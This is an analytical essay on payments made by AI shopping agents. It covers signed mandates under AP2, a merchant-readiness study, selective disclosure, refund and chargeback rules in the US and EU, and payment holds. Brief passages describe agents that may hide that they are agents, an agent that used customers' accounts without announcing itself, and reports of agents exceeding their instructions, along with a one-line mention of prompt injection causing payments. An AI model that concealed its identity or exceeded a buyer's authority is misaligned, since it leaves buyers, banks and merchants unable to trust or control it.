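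de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan prove that no significant settlement can rest on evidence below the floor, and they acknowledge that the proof follows immediately from the definitions. The guarantee concerns the origin of the evidence. A flawless carrier's record would still say nothing about the size of the shoe.

### What merchants' websites leave behind

The merchant-readiness study by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues applied these grades to real shops in autumn 2026. It examined whether published terms settled a purchase, whether an agent could access the site, and what could later prove the terms. The study assessed four large merchants and 330 online stores, and also checked access to 555 sites.

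To test access, the team used a simple program and an automated browser, both of which identified themselves. Three of the four large merchants blocked them from the pages with offers. An AI assistant using an ordinary browser, with a person approving each step, could read those pages at all three. Neither of the self-identified tools could read the home pages of 105 of the 555 sites (18.9%). That share ranged from 8% of sports and venue sites to 43% of travel sites, though there were only 35 travel sites.

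The team scored readiness so that a merchant couldn't look good by hiding its pages. If C is the weighted share of tests with a clear result and L is the weighted share passed, then

score = 100 × L / C

and the true score lies between 100 × L and 100 × (L + 1 − C), depending on how the undecided tests would have gone. Two merchants each scored 50. One had 90% of its tests decided, which put its true score between 45 and 55. The other had 15% decided, so its score could have been anything from 7.5 to 92.5. Of the 330 merchants, 115 had enough decided tests to qualify for a ranking.

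In all four full assessments, every term the team could establish rested on SELF evidence, the agent's own record of what it saw. None of the four merchants offered signed terms before the buyer had to commit. If a merchant later changed its page, the buyer would have only her agent's record as evidence of the old returns policy.

This finding covers only the steps before checkout. AP2 requires the shop to sign the order at checkout, so the team would have missed any order signed there. With no signed offer and no outside witness, SELF was also the only result the grading scheme allowed. Still, few of the sites appeared ready for signed orders through a shopping protocol. Of the 429 sites the team could check, 28 published a UCP profile, and 21 of those profiles pointed to stores on a single commerce platform.

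The team works for Evolutionairy AI, which develops RAILS and has a commercial interest in assessing merchants. The team doesn't claim that the gaps cause disputes, because it lacks the transaction data to show that. The practical advice is still sound, because a shop that signed its returns policy along with its price would give both sides better evidence than a web page it can edit later.

### Showing each party only its part

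AP2's records would reveal a great deal about a buyer if every company received all of them. *Selective disclosure* lets an agent reveal some fields of a signed document and hide the rest without breaking the signature. For each field that may need hiding, software picks a random value called a *salt* and computes

digest = SHA-256(salt, field)

The signed mandate contains the digest in place of the field. To reveal the field, the agent sends it with the salt, and the verifier recomputes the digest and looks for it in the mandate. Like the randomness in the signed order, the salt prevents anyone from guessing the field from its digest. AP2 also lets the trusted surface add decoy digests, so a shop can't count the other shops the buyer considered.

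This protects buyers from casual collection of their data, a substantial gain, but the agent company can still see everything its agent handles. AP2 also allows companies to share mandates under separate agreements, so a buyer's privacy depends partly on contracts she may never see.

The same split makes supervision harder. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 agent orders and skips the quantity check on some of them, so 5% of buyers get an extra pair of half-price shoes. The wallet providers don't see the quantities, and they can't group identical orders either, because the randomness in each order's signature gives it a different hash.

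A supervisor could detect wrong orders without seeing everyone's purchases. It could choose 100 payment records at random and require the shop to produce the matching checkout mandates. If 5% of the orders are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If 1% are wrong, it is 63%. This would expose 100 buyers' purchases instead of 10,000. It therefore seems better to keep purchases private by default, with a legal power to join a sample of records, than to build a central database of everything agents buy. But sampling works only if shops must keep the mandates and the supervisor can tell which payments came from agents.

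### Marking a payment as an agent's

Securities markets routinely mark automated orders. The FIX messaging standard has a yes-or-no field called ManualOrderIndicator, which records whether an order was generated manually or automatically. The older HandlInst field instead contains instructions for how a broker should handle the order. CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchanges, requires ManualOrderIndicator on orders sent to its electronic platform.

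EU law requires more detail. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, an investment firm's transaction report must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm and, separately, the one responsible for executing the trade. Each algorithm has its own identification code. If a person and an algorithm both took part in the execution, the firm uses criteria set beforehand to decide which was primarily responsible. Reports are due by the end of the working day after the trade.

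Payments would benefit from the same separation, because a single "agent involved" flag would cover very different purchases:

| Purchase | Who chose the product | Who approved the final order |
|---|---|---|
| An agent suggests a jacket, and the buyer taps "approve" | Agent | Buyer |
| The overnight shoe | Buyer | Agent, within her limits |
| A one-cent weather forecast | Agent | Agent, from a funded wallet |

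The last column matters most to a bank, and AP2's mandates already record this information, because the agent's key signs the final order only when the buyer hasn't approved it herself. A wallet provider could fill in the flag from the mandate, which is more reliable than the agent's own declaration. The first column would be harder to verify, since nobody else saw the conversation.

Agents may also have a reason not to identify themselves. If shops or banks refuse purchases marked as made by an agent, an agent that types card details into a web form like an ordinary customer will succeed more often. The mark will therefore be accurate only if honest agents are treated reasonably. The merchant study's refusals suggest this risk, though the team sent no unannounced program for comparison and couldn't show that the announcement caused them. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues also cite Amazon's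 case against Perplexity, which concerned a shopping agent that used customers' accounts without announcing itself. In August 2026 a US appeals court vacated the preliminary injunction that Amazon had won.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the shop rebuilds the signed text from the agent's web request and checks it with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The agent also tells the shop its purpose and whether the consumer already has an account there, and it can include payment details, as VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports. The shop checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* adds that each request is time-limited and that nobody can replay it. These checks protect the shop from impostors, but they don't settle what the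 buyer's bank learns, since the bank doesn't see the web request.

Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* proposes standard data on both the agent and the consumer's intent. For card payments in general, EMVCo (2026) says it may consider two additions in future publications: *Know Your Agent*, which would identify the agent and communicate facts about it, and *Agentic Transaction Indicators*, which would show that an agent acted for the consumer. Neither exists yet. The draft framework that mentions them is only a consultation, as PYMNTS points out, and nobody has to adopt it.

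Banks should get such an indicator, preferably with separate values for payments a person approved exactly and payments made within limits set in advance. It would let a card network single out a faulty agent's payments and let a supervisor draw the sample described above. It would reveal little more about the payer, because the bank already knows who paid whom and how much. The agent's identity would be more sensitive if people come to use specialised agents, such as one for managing an illness, so the bank may need only the name of the company that runs the agent.

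### Who reads the records in time

A complete record can settle blame months later without having protected anyone, much like the e-mails that Knight Capital's staff ignored. Whether a record works as oversight depends on who reads it, how soon, and what that reader can do:

| Reader | When | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider's software | Before it issues a payment token | Refuse the payment |
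| Buyer | When she sees a notice | Ask to cancel, and withdraw permission |
| Agent company's staff | Within minutes, if alerts work | Stop every agent |
| Supervisor | Days or months later | Demand changes or impose penalties |
| Dispute handler | After a complaint | Decide who bears the loss |

RAILS tries to have the records checked before a settlement becomes final. Settlements stay provisional, and the payment system must be able to reverse them, until the evidence meets the minimum standard, the verifiers are confident enough, no conflict remains and the time for appeals has passed. A seller might accept the delay for a $40,000 machine part, but verifying the sale of a $199 shoe could cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

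A sudden rise in refusals is an early sign that an agent is misreading limits or that somebody has hijacked it. But under AP2 the shop and the wallet provider send their refusal receipts to the shopping agent, so the company that may have caused the fault has the fullest view of it. A wallet provider can still count its own refusals by agent company every few minutes. If one company's agents normally fail 1% of checks and suddenly fail 20%, the provider should pause their tokens and call the company without waiting for a customer to complain.

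## Refunds, chargebacks and payments that cannot be undone

If the buyer can return the gold sneaker, she doesn't need to check her agent's order as carefully beforehand. She is far more likely to notice that it is a men's 9 when she tries it on than when she reads an approval screen. With the invented figures used earlier (5% of purchases bad, $10 return postage, $1 per interruption), returning every bad pair costs an average of 50 cents per purchase, half the cost of an approval request. Reversal can therefore replace approval when mistakes are cheap to undo, provided that she notices them in time and someone is obliged to refund her.

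Undoing a purchase can mean four different things:

| Step | What it does | What it can leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the order | Stops the shop from sending the shoes | The shop may already have the money |
| Returning the goods | Gives the shop its shoes back | The shop may offer only store credit |
| Recovering the money | Takes the payment back through a bank or card network | The shop may still have a claim for the price |
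| Voiding the contract | Removes the duty to pay | The buyer may still have to collect her refund |

If a buyer's bank takes back her $199 payment while she keeps the shoes, the shop can still sue her for the price. The contract error rules covered under electronic data interchange decide whether the sale was void, but her chance of recovering the money depends much more on how her agent paid than on those rules.

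### How long a payment stays reversible

Cards give buyers the most help in getting their money back. A *chargeback* is a card payment that the buyer's bank takes back from the shop's bank after a complaint. Visa and Mastercard generally allow 120 days to dispute a payment, often counted from the expected delivery date. The shop can contest the claim with evidence. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. A shop that loses gives up the money and usually pays a fee.

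US credit card holders also have a statutory process for disputing billing errors under Regulation Z, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, the card issuer must receive the complaint within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the error. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and never more than 90 days, to resolve the complaint. Meanwhile, cardholders can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report them as delinquent for doing so. They don't have to complain to the shop first.

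SEPA direct debit, the euro area's common system for businesses to collect money from bank accounts, has the simplest refund rule. A consumer can get a payment back from her bank within eight weeks without giving a reason, or within 13 months if she never authorised it. Her bank recovers the money from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. She could therefore get her money back after an agent made a bad choice, without anyone having to decide who was at fault. But the shop needs a direct debit mandate from the buyer, so the method suits a weekly grocery order better than one pair of shoes from an unfamiliar shop.

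When someone sends an instant bank transfer in the euro area, the money arrives within ten seconds, and the payer can't revoke the order once her bank has received it. Banks must first check that the recipient's name matches the account number, which can catch a mistyped account number but not a purchase of the wrong item. Britain requires banks to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending a transfer, up to £85,000, and splits the cost between the sending and receiving banks. The scheme doesn't cover ordinary disputes with a genuine seller.

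Stablecoin payments have no equivalent of a chargeback. Once an x402 payment settles, only the seller can send the money back. The coin's issuer may be able to freeze the seller's address, but that doesn't refund the buyer. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed interpreting its rules on electronic transfers to cover some consumer stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal in May.

| Payment | Buyer's time limit | Who decides | Who usually bears the cost |
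|---|---|---|---|
| Card chargeback | Generally 120 days | Buyer's bank, then the card network | Shop |
| US credit card billing error | 60 days from the statement | Card issuer | Shop |
| SEPA direct debit, any reason | Eight weeks | Buyer | Shop |
| SEPA direct debit, unauthorised | 13 months | Buyer's bank | Shop or its bank |
| EU instant transfer, unauthorised | 13 months | Buyer's bank, then a court | Buyer's bank |
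| EU instant transfer, authorised but regretted | No right to reverse | Seller | Buyer |
| Stablecoin payment | No right to reverse | Seller | Buyer |

An agent that can choose between payment methods therefore also chooses how much protection its principal has. The principal can restrict that choice with AP2's constraint on allowed payment instruments, and a buyer who can't judge the goods beforehand should use it to require a card.

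### An authorised agent that chooses badly

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every requirement the traveller set, but leaves her only an hour between flights to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that she never authorised a ticket she couldn't use, but her bank would reply that she authorised the agent.

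Whether a payment counts as authorised matters because US law caps a consumer's losses only on unauthorised payments. The usual caps are $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards if the consumer reports the problem in time, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

For debit cards and bank accounts in the US, Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody other than the consumer starts without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom she gave her card or login, until she tells her bank that the person may no longer use it. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* adds that if this person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority she gave, she is "fully liable".

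The definition of "person" reproduced by the law collection Lexaris covers people and organisations, but not software. That probably won't help the buyer, because she gave access to the company behind the agent, which is an organisation. Goodwin considers it largely settled law that a user who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank has breached its own security procedures.

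Regulation E would still give buyers some dispute rights over agents' purchases, although Clemens (2026), in *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, argues that they would have none, wherever the mistake happened. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* list incorrect transfers among the errors that a bank must investigate, which could cover a shop that charged $250 for a $199 order. The FAQs also treat a payment as unauthorised if a thief hacks a company with which the consumer shared her account details and uses those details to make the payment. The same should apply if the thief stole them from the agent company.

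Prompt injection is harder to classify. If planted text makes an agent pay for something, a fraudster caused the payment, but the agent the consumer authorised started it. Treating this as theft seems fairer, since she could no more have prevented it than a break-in at the company. The CFPB guidance quoted here doesn't settle this. In August 2025 the bureau asked for comments on a related question, who may act as a consumer's representative in obtaining her financial data. Clemens wants the bureau to clarify that authorising an agent doesn't waive every right to have errors corrected.

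Lawyers disagree about how much this will cost banks. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. Banks may well win most disputes over agents' bad choices, but they still have to investigate those disputes. The CFPB found that one institution broke the rules by summarily denying disputes from customers who had bought from the same merchant before. A bank that rejected every complaint involving an agent would run a similar risk.

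Agent companies may have duties too. Under the same FAQs, a non-bank company counts as a financial institution if it issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers, for example through a mobile wallet. Some agent wallets could meet that test, and their makers would have to investigate errors themselves and couldn't use their terms of service to remove the consumer's rights.

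**Credit cards in the US.** Under Regulation Z, the test is whether the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. *Apparent authority* exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may act for her. Signed mandates could matter a great deal to this test. If the buyer's mandate allows one pair of shoes and the shop accepts an order for two, the shop can hardly claim that she appeared to authorise the second. But if the agent misunderstood her and the mandate she signed lists a men's 9, the shop has her signed permission for that size.

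She can also dispute goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. The CFPB's examples are wrong quantities, late delivery and goods that differ from the agreement. This helps if the agent ordered a women's 9 and a 7 arrived, but probably not if the agent ordered the men's 9 that arrived, because the shop delivered what it had agreed to. The rule also excludes complaints about the quality of goods she has accepted.

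Firms in the US have less protection than consumers. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a firm and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the firm generally has to honour the payment, even if nobody at the firm authorised it. A firm that gives its purchasing agent the codes for that procedure should assume it will pay for the agent's mistakes.

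Under the EU's PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with her payment provider. If she did, the payment is still authorised when her agent buys the wrong shoe. But if her bank never agreed to accept an open mandate and never authenticated her, she might have a claim even if the agent bought what she wanted. Banks therefore have good reason to refuse unattended payments until their contracts provide for them.

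If a payment is unauthorised, the bank must refund it quickly. *Payment services* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) concerned a woman in Poland who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website and used the login details she entered there to take about €700. The bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. On 15 October the court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day and argue about negligence afterwards. The only exception is for a bank that reasonably suspects fraud by the customer and reports its grounds to the authorities. To recover the money, the bank must prove that the customer acted with gross negligence or intent.

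That order of events favours the buyer if somebody steals her banking credentials from an agent. The bank might later argue that she was grossly negligent in typing her password into an agent, but she would have her money back in the meantime. The ruling doesn't cover a purchase that was authorised but turned out to be a bad one.

The regulation that will replace much of PSD2 also concentrates on fraud. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on the 14th, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Subject to conditions, banks would have 15 business days to refund customers tricked by someone posing as the bank. A seller that misleads a shopping agent isn't posing as the bank, so the buyer would need another ground for a refund.

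Chargeflow, which sells software for handling chargebacks, reported in November that no US, EU or UK law in force specifically addressed purchases by agents. It expects the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act to be the first. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that US Representative Bill Foster asked in June whether the law was ready for a payment that "goes off the rails" because of an agent. It is unclear how courts will apply general product liability, consumer and agency law to these systems, according to Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*.

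### Fourteen days to change one's mind

EU consumers who buy goods online from a business can withdraw from the contract within 14 days of delivery, without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but it can wait until the goods come back or the buyer proves that she has sent them. The buyer normally pays the return postage, and she may owe something if, for example, she has worn shoes rather than just tried them on.

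For buyers in the EU, the right of withdrawal solves most of the problem with final-sale shoes, because a shop can't remove that right by labelling an ordinary pair "final sale". In the EU, an agent company could safely let more purchases through without asking the buyer than it could in the United States, which has no general right of this kind for online shopping.

Since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online function for withdrawing from a purchase. An agent could use it on the buyer's instructions, or at least remind her on the tenth day that she has four days left to withdraw.

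The exceptions include many purchases that people would like to delegate:

- hotel rooms, car hire and leisure events booked for a specific date
- goods made to the buyer's specifications
- food and other goods that spoil quickly
- sealed goods that the buyer can't return for health or hygiene reasons once she has opened them
- goods or services whose price follows financial markets

The right to withdraw doesn't cover most passenger transport, so the traveller with the tight connection can't withdraw. The concertgoer with two separate seats can't either.

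A buyer of digital content loses the right to cancel once the download starts, provided that she has expressly consented to an immediate start and acknowledged that she will lose the right. An agent could tick the boxes for both without showing her either one. A court might treat the ticks as hers because the agent acts for her, but a cautious seller would want the acknowledgement in the mandate she signed.

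### What card companies promise

American Express has gone furthest. In April 2026, American Express' *The next generation of commerce* described a planned *Agent Purchase Protection* for its US credit cards. It would cover the full charge, plus other reasonable charges that the error directly causes. The conditions are fairly strict:

- The agent must be registered with the company and use its developer kit.
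- The agent must send the company a statement of what the customer wanted, which she has authenticated.
- The purchase must deviate from that statement.
- She must first try to return the goods, where that is possible.

The company can refuse a claim if the buyer's request was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". That exception covers many of the purchases for which people most want an agent's judgement.

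The third condition also limits the cover. If the agent recorded a men's 9 and the buyer authenticated that record without noticing the mistake, the purchase would match her stated intent and the cover wouldn't apply. The terms mostly cover errors that an agent makes after she has signed. AP2's verifiers should already block many of those, although the cover would help when a shop skips its check on quantity. The cover would be much more valuable if the authenticated record included the buyer's own words.

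Under the April terms, the protection was to come "in the future". By November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. More generally, it advises giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance.

Visa's rules put duties on companies that offer agent payments instead of promising refunds to cardholders. Goodwin explains that such a company must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Following these rules probably protects the company from fines from Visa, but a customer can still sue it for breaking its contract or exceeding the authority she gave.

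Other issuers have responded by restricting agents' access. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an October Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report. In November, JPMorgan began blocking agents from shopping with credit cards that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Two weeks later, American Express told customers that agents signing in with customers' credentials might lose access, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

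Blocking agents that use a customer's credentials is reasonable because the bank can't distinguish them from the customer. But it pushes people towards registered agents, and issuers that accept only those agents ought to say what they will refund.

### Adding a way back

A payment method without refunds can still support them if the seller doesn't get the money immediately. There are several ways to arrange this.

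Card payments already separate *authorisation*, when the bank reserves the money, from *capture*, when the shop collects it. Hotels and petrol stations use this gap because they don't know the final bill at the start. If an agent buys something while the buyer is asleep, the shop could delay capture to give the buyer time to cancel. If the shop never captures the payment, the reservation lapses.

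With *escrow*, a third party holds the money until both sides have met agreed conditions. This works with bank transfers and stablecoins, but somebody has to run the service and decide disputes. *Delayed settlement* is simpler. The payment provider accepts the order and waits a fixed time before paying the seller, so nobody needs to judge the goods unless the buyer objects.

Stablecoin payments can follow similar rules through a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and holds the money. Coinbase and Shopify's Commerce Payments Protocol, released in 2025, copies authorisation and capture. An operator can reserve the buyer's coins, then collect them for the shop or return them. The buyer can reclaim uncollected coins after a deadline. Circle, which issues USDC, published an experimental Refund Protocol the same year. It lets an arbiter refund a buyer during a lock-up period, but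 the arbiter can't send the money to an address of their own choosing.

Under these contracts, the buyer has to trust the arbiter, the operator and whoever wrote the code instead of the seller. That is sensible for a $200 purchase from a stranger but makes little sense for a one-cent weather forecast, because a minute of a human arbiter's time would cost more than the payment.

### A 24-hour hold on $200

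In this example, the price of the overnight shoe is rounded to $200, including shipping. The shop agrees to wait 24 hours before capturing the payment and sending the shoes, and the buyer's bank notifies her of the order. The right-hand column shows who would bear the loss if the agent had chosen the wrong shoe.

| Time after the order | What happens | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (3 a.m.) | The agent orders, the bank reserves $200 and the shop sets a pair aside | Shop, which has no money and can't sell the pair |
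| 0 to 5 hours | The buyer sleeps | Shop |
| 5 hours (8 a.m.) | She sees the order and can cancel free of charge | Shop, which may have to resell the pair |
| 5 to 24 hours | She says nothing | Shop |
| 24 hours | The shop captures $200 and sends the shoes | Buyer, unless she has a right to return them |
| 24 to 72 hours | The parcel travels | Buyer for the wrong choice; shop if the parcel doesn't arrive |
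| 72 hours | The shoes arrive | Buyer, subject to any return or withdrawal right |

The hold lets the buyer make the decision she couldn't make at three in the morning, without losing the shoes. The reserved $200 also makes this a better deal for the shop than an unpaid reservation. But the shop must wait until the hold ends to send the parcel, because if it sends it at hour six and she cancels at hour eight, the shop has neither the shoes nor the money.

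The hold also lets her cancel for free and buy more cheaply elsewhere if the resale price falls to $150 during the day. If the chance of such a fall is 30% and buyers always cancel when it happens, the hold costs the shop an average of $15 per pair (0.3 × $50). This is less of a problem for a limited edition with a waiting list, because the shop can sell a cancelled pair to the next person at full price.

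Most of the hold's benefit comes in the first few hours after she wakes. Ending it at noon would leave her four hours to look at the order and would reduce the shop's exposure from 24 hours to nine. She could also confirm the order sooner, on a screen the agent doesn't control, so the shop can send the shoes.

With a stablecoin, the $200 leaves her wallet at the start and sits in the contract. If the contract automatically pays the shop at the deadline, a buyer who never saw the notice pays for the wrong shoes. If it automatically returns the money, a shop whose software is down at hour 24 loses a valid sale. For a purchase within signed limits, paying the shop by default seems reasonable, as long as the notice came from someone other than the agent.

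### Abuse, small shops and losses that money can't repair

Easy reversal will tempt some buyers to cheat. Someone who dislikes what her agent chose can claim that the shop failed to deliver as agreed, which Goodwin calls "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". In *2026*, a presentation for merchants, Ben-Ami and Kaur (2026) expect legitimate mistakes, confusion and remorse to cause more trouble than traditional fraud. An agent could also very easily abuse cancellations by ordering the same shoes from five shops and cancelling the other four orders once the first pair arrives.

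Wallet providers could discourage this by counting cancellations and ending free holds for customers who abuse them. Signed orders help with false claims, because a card issuer can compare the delivery with the order. Neither measure would, or should, stop a buyer from using a genuine right to return the goods.

The burden on small shops is a more serious objection. If a shop buys a pair of shoes for $180 and sells it for $200, a chargeback in which the buyer keeps the shoes costs the shop $180 plus, say, a $20 fee, so it needs ten more sales to recover the $200. Large merchants can make the agent company accept this risk by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power. Processors may also penalise or drop a shop with too many chargebacks, even if one careless agent caused most of them.

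When an agent departs from the buyer's recorded request, the company that provides the agent should reimburse her, and a shop that followed the signed order should keep its money. The company can improve the agent and spread the cost over all its customers, whereas the shop never saw the conversation. This rule would make agents more expensive, and companies would probably limit what they cover, as American Express has. It also wouldn't work for someone who runs free software on her own computer, because there is no company to reimburse her. She is better off giving the agent a small balance and treating that as the most she can lose.

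Some losses remain even when every payment is reversible. A concertgoer can't return a ticket after the concert. If an agent tells a shop about a medical condition to get a recommendation, the shop still knows about it after a full refund. A $300 refund for a flight doesn't cover a replacement that now costs $450, and cancelling the flight may leave the traveler with a hotel room she can't use. Trading firms had a similar worry about annulled trades during the flash crash.

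In these cases the person has to act before the agent does. She might approve the exact ticket, forbid the agent to share health information, or have it hold the flight and the hotel until she can accept both together. A refund only returns the price she paid, so the right to one can replace her approval only when the price is most of what she could lose.
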